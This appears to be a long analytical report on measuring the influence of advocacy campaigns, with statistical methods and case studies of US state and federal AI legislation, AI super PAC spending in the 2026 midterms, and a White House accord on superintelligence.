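| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Policy had therefore changed on 40 of the 98 issues after four years. A commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute thought that 40% was an excellent success rate for Washington. But a change in policy isn't a victory for everyone who wanted change, because on 22 of the issues, groups seeking different changes worked against one another. Chicago Reference's description of the book gives 60% as the share of lobbying campaigns that failed, which is also a mistake, because any group defending the existing policy got what it wanted on the issues where nothing changed.

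Money and other resources were poor predictors of success. When Baumgartner and colleagues compared rival sides on the same issue, the side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money, members or allies in high office, won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Among individual organisations, the strongest correlation between any resource and success was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

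The president's position mattered much more. The administration actively opposed the existing policy on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on eight of them within four years. It actively defended the existing policy on 18, and policy changed significantly on only three. In the researchers' model, a typical side that wanted change had a 24% chance of getting any within two years if the administration wasn't defending the existing policy and a 6% chance if it was.

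Presidents may also prefer to join fights they expect to win, so these figures probably exaggerate their influence. The study is more than 20 years old and covers only the American federal government. Still, an evaluator needs a starting estimate of how often such efforts succeed, and the study is a better source for one than a campaign's own history.

### Why studies of influence so often find nothing

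In a 2013 review of research on lobbying, the political scientist David Lowery noted that researchers had often looked for lobbying's influence and failed to find any. He considered two broad explanations, that lobbying matters less than people think or that the studies can't detect the influence it has.

Competition is one reason a study could miss real influence. Suppose two sides each spend £1 million on a bill and cancel each other out. A researcher would find that spending had no effect, even though either side would have lost if it had stopped. Baumgartner and colleagues think something like this happened on many of the issues they studied, because a well-funded push for change tends to attract well-funded opponents. Rich and poor groups also often joined the same side. Telephone companies campaigning against a tax on phone bills, for example, recruited consumer groups and organisations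 representing Mexican Americans. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so comparing individual groups can't show much benefit from being rich.

One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. When that side wanted change, policy changed on five of 12 issues (42%). The researchers see this as a sign that a lopsided advantage helps, but the rate for all 98 issues was almost the same. Defenders of the existing policy kept it on six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, though seven cases are too few to learn much from.

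Existing policy may reflect earlier lobbying, and some groups win by keeping an issue from coming up. A study that starts with current disputes would miss both kinds of influence.

Researchers can also miss a campaign's effect by studying the wrong stage of the legislative process. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on individual bills are public. Lobbying, especially against a bill, predicted what happened to it. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but did not win over the legislators on the committee handling the bill, so a researcher who studied only committee votes would have found no effect.

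The finding is a correlation, so it could partly reflect groups choosing bills that were already likely to advance. This is less of a concern for lobbying against bills. Opponents have little reason to fight a bill that is likely to fail anyway, so their choices should make lobbying look less effective than it is.

### How process tracing works

In process tracing, an evaluator looks for the evidence that each rival explanation for a change in the law should have left behind, including any evidence against the campaign's influence.

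Some evaluators estimate the probability that a campaign was necessary for a law using Bayes' rule, which gives how much to revise an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the campaign was necessary. She then finds an email in which an official asks the campaign for a draft clause. She thinks such emails turn up in 40% of cases where a campaign was necessary and 10% of cases where it wasn't, so the email is four times as likely if the campaign was necessary.

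In a hypothetical set of 100 laws like this one, the campaign was necessary for 20, and eight of those (40%) have such an email. Eight of the other 80 (10%) also have one. The campaign was therefore necessary for half of the 16 laws with an email, so finding one should raise the evaluator's confidence that the campaign was necessary from 20% to 50%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false:

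new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is = (20 ÷ 80) × 4 = 1, or 50%

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same email would raise confidence from 5% to only about 17%, but from 50% to 80%. Two careful people can therefore read the same email and disagree about the campaign, but they can see that the disagreement comes from their starting estimates.

Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through a similar case where one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy. The first two columns of figures below are her illustrative estimates. The last two are calculated from those estimates, with a starting confidence of 20%.

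| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there wasn't | Confidence if found | Confidence if sought and missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages of identical text | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| Confidential drafts shared beforehand | 70% | 15% | 54% | 8% |
| Broad agreement between the documents | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

Broad agreement between a document and a campaign's positions is weak evidence of influence, because many organisations want similar things, though campaigns often cite it as proof. Disagreement on most points is much stronger evidence that the document was not written under the campaign's influence, although it doesn't rule that out.

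Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Befani gives the example of interviews in which each person's account is only 1.5 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Six of them would raise confidence in the theory from 50% to 92%. But if the six people worked on the campaign together and have told the story to one another for years, their accounts are closer to one piece of evidence than six.

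She also warns evaluators about confirmation bias, the habit of looking harder for evidence that supports what one already believes. An evaluator hired by a campaign may read all its correspondence with a ministry and never ask which other groups were writing to the same officials. The evidence then seems less likely under other explanations than it really is. Putting numbers on these likelihoods doesn't prevent the bias, but it lets critics dispute a specific estimate.

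The question has to be specific too. An evaluator can check whether officials used a certain document to write a certain clause, but "the campaign influenced the government" is too vague to test. Donors usually want to know whether the law would have passed without the campaign, and proof that the campaign wrote a clause doesn't settle that. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* describes using the method on a policy change in Uganda, where researchers soon learned that the network they were studying had not produced the change by itself.

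### Drafts, dates and awkward admissions

The strongest evidence is hard to explain unless the campaign influenced the law. For example, successive drafts can show that a clause was added between Monday and Friday, and a dated email can show that the campaign sent the clause's wording on Wednesday. Dates can also rule out a campaign as the cause, as when White House staff had nearly finished their AIDS plan before Bono's bus tour began.

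Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. A minister who would like credit for a law but admits that her department took it from a campaign is more believable than the campaign's director making the same claim. A director who admits that the law would have passed anyway is also believable.

Text comparison means searching a law for wording it shares with a campaign's proposals. Software can do this across thousands of pages, and others can easily check the result. Its main weakness is that a match doesn't show who copied whom. The campaign may have taken the phrase from an earlier government paper, or the campaign and the lawmakers may both have taken it from a third group. OpenAI's 2022 requests to the EU resemble part of the final AI Act, for example, but other companies wanted similar things. Text comparison also misses a campaign that persuaded ministers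 to legislate and left the drafting to them.

Interviews with insiders can reveal what documents leave out, such as a phone call or a threat to resign. The main weakness of these interviews is that the people who know most usually have a stake in the account they give. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that people may judge rivals for the same grants too harshly and friends too kindly. An evaluator should also interview people who opposed the law, and ask each person about others' roles before their own.

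An evaluator can also compare similar campaigns that had different results. Teles and Schmitt describe the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had years of work, plenty of money and some business support behind them. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, so those shared advantages alone can't explain the health campaign's success.

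The main weakness of such comparisons is that two campaigns always differ in more than the feature being studied. Health care and climate change differ in who pays, who benefits and how soon. Teles and Schmitt also acknowledge that the results may have differed mainly because of luck.

### Should funders judge the campaign or the organisation?

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should mostly evaluate advocacy organisations instead of single campaigns. A good organisation will lose many campaigns, because politics is unpredictable and its opponents learn. So a funder should ask whether the organisation notices when conditions change, drops tactics that have stopped working, keeps good staff and has the trust of policymakers. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines many unreliable sources and relies on long experience of the place.

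They also want funders to support many different groups and judge the grants as a whole over a long period. Most of the grants will seem wasted, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. A long period matters because later legislators can undo a law. The American tax reform of 1986 looked like a triumph, but later Congresses gradually dismantled it.

Teles and Schmitt had named the Walton Family Foundation as one that already funded organisations in the way they recommended. Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the foundation disagreed with them, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They argue that a campaign can set out beforehand what it will do, what should result and how anyone could check. Their example is a teaching charity that the foundation paid to write reports on teacher quality. One report was measured by press coverage and downloads, and the American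 education secretary also cited it in public.

The paper is right that written goals make it harder to claim success afterwards. But its measures record attention, and it treats the secretary's citation as clear evidence of impact when he may have quoted the report because he already agreed with it. The example therefore supports the paper's claim that funders can measure a campaign's early steps, but it provides little evidence about whether the campaign changed the law.

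A better objection to Teles and Schmitt is that an organisation's reputation comes largely from its past campaigns. If nobody can tell whether those campaigns worked, a group that was lucky twice will seem skilled, and donors will keep funding it. Funders who rely on judgement also need to be close to the people they judge, which makes it harder to stop funding them. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a compromise in which funders score each project on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions. Funders could later check whether high-scoring projects succeeded more often, which would test their own judgement as well as the campaigns.

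### An experiment for a briefing tour

A campaign that briefs lawmakers can get much firmer evidence about its own part of the process than about whether it changed a law. Magee points out that experiments can't settle every debate about advocacy but can answer specific tactical questions, such as whether briefings produce signatures. The easiest design is to randomise the order of the meetings, since staff can't meet 600 lawmakers in one month and some will have to wait anyway.

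The campaign would list the lawmakers who haven't signed, remove any it has to see immediately, such as the chair of a committee about to vote, and randomly divide the rest into two groups of 300. Staff would invite the first group to meetings and not contact the second for six months. They would then count the signatures in both groups before inviting the second. The comparison is intent-to-treat, so lawmakers who decline still count as invited. If half accepted, there would be 150 meetings. García Martínez gave about eight introductory briefings a month for ControlAI, so three people working at her pace could hold about that many in six months.

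How small an effect could this experiment detect? Suppose that about 5% of all 600 lawmakers sign during the six months. By the usual standards, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) = 2.8 × 0.0178 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The square root is the standard error, here about 1.8 points, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the invitations had no effect, chance would produce a "significant" gap in one experiment in 20. Adding 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it would detect a true difference of this size four times in five.

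If an average of 5% of lawmakers sign across the two groups, a 5-point difference means roughly 2.5% sign in one and 7.5% in the other, so invitations would have to triple the rate. If 5% would sign without an invitation, the gap would have to be about 6 points, because higher rates vary more. If only half of the invited lawmakers attend, a 5-point effect of the invitation requires a 10-point effect among those who attend.

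Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,860 lawmakers per group, or about 3,700 in total, but the UK Parliament has only about 1,400 members. A campaign in one country may therefore never distinguish a small effect from none, so an unclear result wouldn't prove that briefings fail.

Large effects are much easier to detect. Nearly half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to sign. If half the invited lawmakers came to a briefing and half of those signed, 25% of the invited group would sign. If only 3% of the waiting group signed, about 40 lawmakers in each group would be enough to show the difference. A campaign that believes its briefings cause most of its signatures could test that belief with a trial of this size.

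Zelizer's experiments in a southern legislature suggest that lawmakers take cues from colleagues, and this would distort the result. Suppose nine lawmakers in each group of 300 would sign on their own, and 24 in the invited group sign, so the invitations directly cause 15 signatures. Those 15 signatories then persuade five colleagues in the waiting group, raising its total to 14. The measured gain is 24 − 14 = 10, but the true gain is 15 + 5 = 20.

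The bias can also go the other way. If waiting lawmakers hear that a meeting is coming and put off signing until then, the briefings will look more effective than they are.

The campaign can reduce these problems by randomising groups of colleagues, such as members who share an office or come from the same region, so that friends are invited or left waiting together. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because friends tend to decide alike and five of them provide less information than five strangers. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' decisions, the smallest detectable difference rises from 5 points to about 6. The campaign could measure cue-taking by inviting half the members in some groups and none in others, then comparing the uninvited members in the two kinds of group.

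Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure signatures, not changes to the law. The campaign could also count speeches, amendments and votes, but fewer lawmakers take those steps, so the experiment would need even larger groups.

### From cost per signature to cost per law

Donors want to know what their money achieves, and campaigns often report the cost per signature because it is easy to calculate. A campaign that spends £1 million and collects signatures from 100 lawmakers has paid £10,000 for each. If an experiment suggests that 40 of those lawmakers would have signed anyway, the campaign has paid about £17,000 for each of the 60 signatures it added.

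To get from signatures to laws, an evaluator has to estimate how much the campaign raised the chance of the law passing:

cost per expected law = cost ÷ (chance with the campaign − chance without it)

If the 60 extra signatures raised the chance from 4% to 6%, the cost is £1 million ÷ 0.02 = £50 million per expected law. "Expected" means on average. If donors paid for 50 such campaigns, about one would produce a law that wouldn't otherwise have passed, and the other 49 would change nothing. If only half of such laws keep their main duties and get enforced, the cost doubles to £100 million.

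The estimated cost per law depends mostly on how much the campaign raised the law's probability of passing, which is also the number with the least evidence. An error in the share of signatures the campaign caused might change the cost by a factor of two or three. But reasonable people could put the rise in probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, which gives a cost per law from £1 billion down to £10 million.

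Signatures also don't all raise the chance of a law by the same amount. They make the most difference when a vote is close, and the next £1 million of spending may bring in fewer of them than the last. Extra campaigning may even reduce the chance of a law if it alarms the industry into spending more to oppose it.

The same calculation can be applied to Miotti and colleagues' estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year. If the spending lasted five years and a ban were impossible without it, the cost would be $250 million ÷ 0.1 = $2.5 billion per expected ban. Someone who thinks a ban would prevent human extinction could reasonably call that cheap. If the true chance were 0.1%, the cost would be $250 billion. Miotti and colleagues' figures also imply that raising the chance from 10% to 30% would take another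 $450 million a year, more than four times as much per percentage point as the first 10%.

Baumgartner's results offer a rough check on such estimates. In the model, a typical side seeking a change the administration opposed had a 6% chance of getting any change within two years, with all its members' lobbying combined. A single campaign in that position that claims to have raised the chance of change by 10 percentage points is claiming more than its whole side could usually expect, and should have to show why its case is different.

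## Have campaigns changed any AI law?

Campaigners have helped change American AI law, mostly in the states. California's law on the most capable AI models would probably not exist without them, and they helped stop Congress from suspending such laws nationwide. It is much less clear who deserves the credit for New York's law. By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the binding rules on advanced AI that campaigners promoted that autumn.

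Each of the three cases has a rating for how much AI safety campaign groups influenced the law. The groups were "probably necessary" if the law would most likely have turned out differently without them. They "contributed" if they took traceable action that helped bring about the result, though others might have brought it about anyway. A case is "undetermined" if the evidence is about equally consistent with the groups having influence and having none.

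### How the Senate came to drop a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported this moratorium because they didn't want to follow 50 different sets of rules. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

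Opponents had campaigned against the moratorium throughout June. A petition from several non-profits had more than 25,000 signatures on 4 June (Axios, *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium*, 2025) and more than 60,000 two weeks later (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, 2025). A letter from state legislators had 260 signatures, split almost evenly between the parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

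Even so, the moratorium looked safe on Sunday 29 June, because Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its loudest Republican critic, had agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate version. The deal, which lasted about a day, cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

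| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June | Blackburn and Cruz agree their compromise |
| Sunday night | LawAI, a legal research group, warns that the exemptions may not work |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, asks Steve Bannon for an hour of his show to attack the deal |
| Monday morning | Bannon phones Blackburn and offers his audience's support |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | Blackburn announces that she is leaving the deal |
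| Monday, 9 p.m. | She files an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell |
| Tuesday, after 4 a.m. | The Senate votes 99–1 |

The amendment passed 99–1, but the contest was much closer. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a blog post about the vote, describes a narrow win that Republican leaders turned into a show of unity once they knew they had lost. The 47 Democrats and three Republicans, including Blackburn, gave her amendment 50 votes. It needed 51, because a tie defeats an amendment, and Susan Collins of Maine supplied the last one. Without Blackburn, it would have been one vote short unless another Republican had switched, so whether campaigning affected the outcome depends largely on why she changed her mind.

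The timing fits the safety groups' account. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and suggests that Blackburn might have kept to the deal if not for the work of LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes the same argument, that a loophole in the deal would make Tennessee lose its protections for children and artists. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language".

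It fits Bannon and Davis's account equally well. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. That is an average of 90 contacts per senator, more than the 22 to 65 calls per lawmaker that Bergan and Cole tested in Michigan. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. But Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had also opposed the moratorium, said events "basically went down the way" the two men described. His account is the most believable of these because he had every reason to credit groups like his own instead.

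Blackburn's wording is weak evidence of Davis's influence. She said the deal could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and Davis complained to Nguyen about harm to children, stolen copyright and the silencing of conservatives. But Blackburn had championed children and musicians for years, so only the mention of conservatives suggests his influence.

The governors are a poor explanation for her reversal because they had spoken out before she made the deal, but they help explain why other Republicans followed her so easily. The state legislators' letter isn't a fully separate explanation, since *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and child-safety groups among the letter's organisers.

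Concern for children and musicians best explains Blackburn's decisions. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) gives Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass a children's online safety bill as her main reasons. One of those state laws, the ELVIS Act of 2024, protects musicians from unauthorised copies of their voices. She accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared such laws, then rejected it when she decided it didn't. Transformer therefore calls the result more a win for groups that oppose the technology companies than for AI safety. It thinks a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

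I rate the safety groups as having contributed. The count was so close on Monday night that the whole coalition, from Bannon to the bereaved parents who appealed to senators, was probably necessary. The main objection to giving the safety groups any credit is that others were making the same point. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) attacked the new text on Monday, and by 8 a.m. Davis was calling that text worse than the original. If LawAI had published nothing, Blackburn would probably still have heard the warning. An interviewer could test this by asking Davis where he got his reading of the text. If he got it from LawAI, the safety groups also helped to start the populists' campaign.

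The vote left states free to legislate, but supporters of a moratorium tried again that November, seeking to put one in a defence bill. In December, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force for this in January 2026, but that other agencies' parts of the plan stalled.

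### From a veto to a law in California

California's attempt to regulate the most capable AI models began with people explaining AI risk to lawmakers. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* describes how the author's former girlfriend was asked to brief a state senator and heard months later that he had been thinking hard about how to help. The rest of that account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, so it favors their side.

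Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea or helped write the text. SB 1047's sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths.

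OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and several Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it. Opponents said Congress should make such rules. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Wiener said he had heard this argument before, from telecoms companies that were themselves stopping Congress from acting. He softened the bill in August 2024, partly to meet requests from Anthropic. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

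When Newsom vetoed the bill, he said he would ask AI experts to help develop better rules. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and in July he expanded it along these lines. Encode was again a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

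SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and follow them. It dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a single bill:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
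| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

There are three possible explanations for SB 53 besides the campaign. Newsom's experts certainly shaped the text, but he appointed them in response to SB 1047, so their report was an indirect result of the campaign. The companies may also have stopped minding, since by 2025 the leading developers had promised to publish safety plans and the EU's AI Act was about to require similar work. That explains why a mild bill could pass better than it explains why anyone wrote one. Finally, Newsom, a likely candidate for president, may well have wanted to show that he could regulate AI while Washington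 did not, but he still needed a bill to sign.

For these reasons I think the campaign was probably necessary for California to have a law like this in 2025. The best argument against this is that Wiener didn't need campaigners. He represented the city where many of the AI companies are based, had taken on powerful industries before, and had published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, before SB 1047 had any official sponsors. A large state with a keen legislator might have passed a transparency law by 2025 without any campaign. To find out, an evaluator would need Wiener's correspondence from 2023, which would show who made the first approach.

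The campaign's effect on companies' behaviour is also easy to exaggerate, because the companies had already published much of what SB 53 requires. The law makes it harder for them to stop publishing it, and a developer that breaks its own published promises now risks a fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

State Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it. The Software and Information Industry Association urged lawmakers to withdraw it, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Both houses passed it by large majorities in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to decide whether to sign it.

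Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the bill with language based on California's SB 53, cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

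The amendments have at least three possible causes. Hochul said she wanted New York and California to have a common standard. Technology companies had lobbied her for six months for lighter duties. About a week before she acted, Trump had signed his order against state AI laws, which made a law unlike any other state's riskier to defend. Each of these would favor a text close to California's, so the similarity doesn't show which of them mattered. Hochul's successive drafts might show that lobbying did, if one of them repeats wording from a company's letter that isn't in SB 53.

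The safety groups' effect on the law is undetermined. They supported the bill, but a sponsor who understood the technology and wanted to regulate it might have passed much the same text without them. The public record contains no action by a campaign group shortly before a key decision that is comparable to LawAI's overnight analysis. RAISE did borrow from SB 1047 at the start and from SB 53 at the end, so if campaigners were necessary for the California bills, I think they were indirectly necessary for much of New York's text. I still rate their effect as undetermined because this credits the campaign in Sacramento and leaves open whether campaigning in Albany achieved anything.

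### Leading the Future and its rivals

The industry's most prominent response to laws like these was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. It supports one light set of federal rules in place of state laws. It had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Most of the money came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta set up its own super PACs to fight state rules.

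Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's fundraising arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 and says it aims to counter the industry's super PACs.

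Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which had two races still uncalled. Both networks concentrated on the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

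| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House seat, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group spent $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana House seat | Leading the Future spent over $500,000 for the Republican Aaron Flint; Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint won his primary and lost in November |
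| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | A Public First super PAC spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California House seat | Guardrails Alliance opposed the Democrat Jimmy Gomez and spent $300,000 for his challenger | Gomez lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million for the Republican Byron Donalds | Donalds won, then supported state AI rules |

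### Why a winning candidate doesn't prove that the money worked

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, which may explain why its record looks better than Public First's. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes the group's Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma, both endorsed by Trump, as front-runners. The group won 41 of its 48 races, about as many as forecasters would have expected if, for example, they had given its candidates an average 85% chance of winning before it spent anything (48 × 0.85 ≈ 41).

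Public First's ten wins would be stronger evidence that its spending worked if its candidates had started with worse odds. If its 17 candidates had an average chance of 40%, about seven would be expected to win. Even if the spending had no effect, ten or more would win by luck about one time in eleven. Nobody has published such odds for either group, so the win rates are weak evidence of what the spending achieved.

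The Democrats also had a very good year, winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, including some in places that had long voted Republican. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so Graham's defeat reflects the national mood more than AI money. The same mood would have helped the Democrats Public First backed even without Anthropic's support.

The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret because many of them didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that repeated Trump's praise of a Utah congresswoman. If that ad worked, it was because Republicans in Utah like Trump. The article also quotes Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. He blamed the money, but a margin that large suggests he might have lost anyway.

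Both sides talk about the Bores primary more than any other case. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and he lost, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. The attacks may even have helped him at first. He was far from being the front-runner when they began, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that becoming the industry's first target had boosted his campaign. He might have lost by more if both networks had stayed out.

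Kalla and Broockman's experiments give some reason to think the groups were right to focus on primaries, because campaign contact persuades more people when voters can't rely on party labels. But many things affect the result of a single primary, so to measure the effect of its spending, a super PAC would have to randomise its advertising, as Rick Perry's campaign did.

Helping elect a candidate also doesn't guarantee how they will vote. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the group also backed heavily, has called for federal guardrails. Spending can also influence lawmakers without changing who wins, an effect that election results wouldn't show. For example, a member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores may avoid sponsoring an AI bill.

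That fear may have weakened since the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg (in a report carried by NDTV Profit) that lawmakers would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. That figure isn't comparable with the 6% who named AI as a top issue early that summer, partly because it also covers data centres, which many voters dislike because of their effect on electricity bills.

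### The federal bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an autumn 2026 bill that Bernie Sanders promoted at the Pro-Human Assembly, would ban the development of superintelligence. He and Greg Casar define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years and, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), companies could be forced to dissolve.

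Campaigners can claim some credit for this bill, since Zvi Mowshowitz credits the book by Yudkowsky and Soares with persuading Casar. It is harder to tell what else prompted the bill, because the reported dates differ. MeriTalk says Sanders introduced it on 3 September, while the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported it as new on 23 September. The Hugging Face break-in could have influenced the sponsors on either date, and Jacob Coxon's resignation could have too if the later date is right.

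The bill had almost no chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make it a priority in the next one, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new Senate majority will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has said that his government will encourage superintelligence.

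A less ambitious effort shows clearer signs of pressure from campaigners. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have required outside audits of the largest AI developers every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) describes a letter against the ban from legislators in 42 states, written with Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group also bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, and helped run a petition there that gathered over 4,000 signatures.

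By November Trahan was rewriting the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The changes are close to what the campaigners wanted. But her party had just won both houses, so she also had much less need for a Republican partner or for concessions to him. If she had already narrowed the freeze in drafts written before the election, the campaigners would have a much stronger claim to have influenced her.

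### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after the report on the Sanders bill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

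| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Never build superintelligence; pause advanced AI until rules exist | Publish safety plans and pay for audits every six months | Keep internal controls and use an outside auditor |
| Who oversees it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | An office in the Commerce Department | Someone Trump names |
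| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None |
| Position by early December 2026 | Awaiting action in a Congress about to end | Trahan was rewriting the later bill | Signed |

The accord and the June draft both involve outside auditors. The draft would have given auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and imposed large fines on developers that didn't comply. Under the accord, a company that disliked its auditor's findings would risk embarrassment but could leave at any time.

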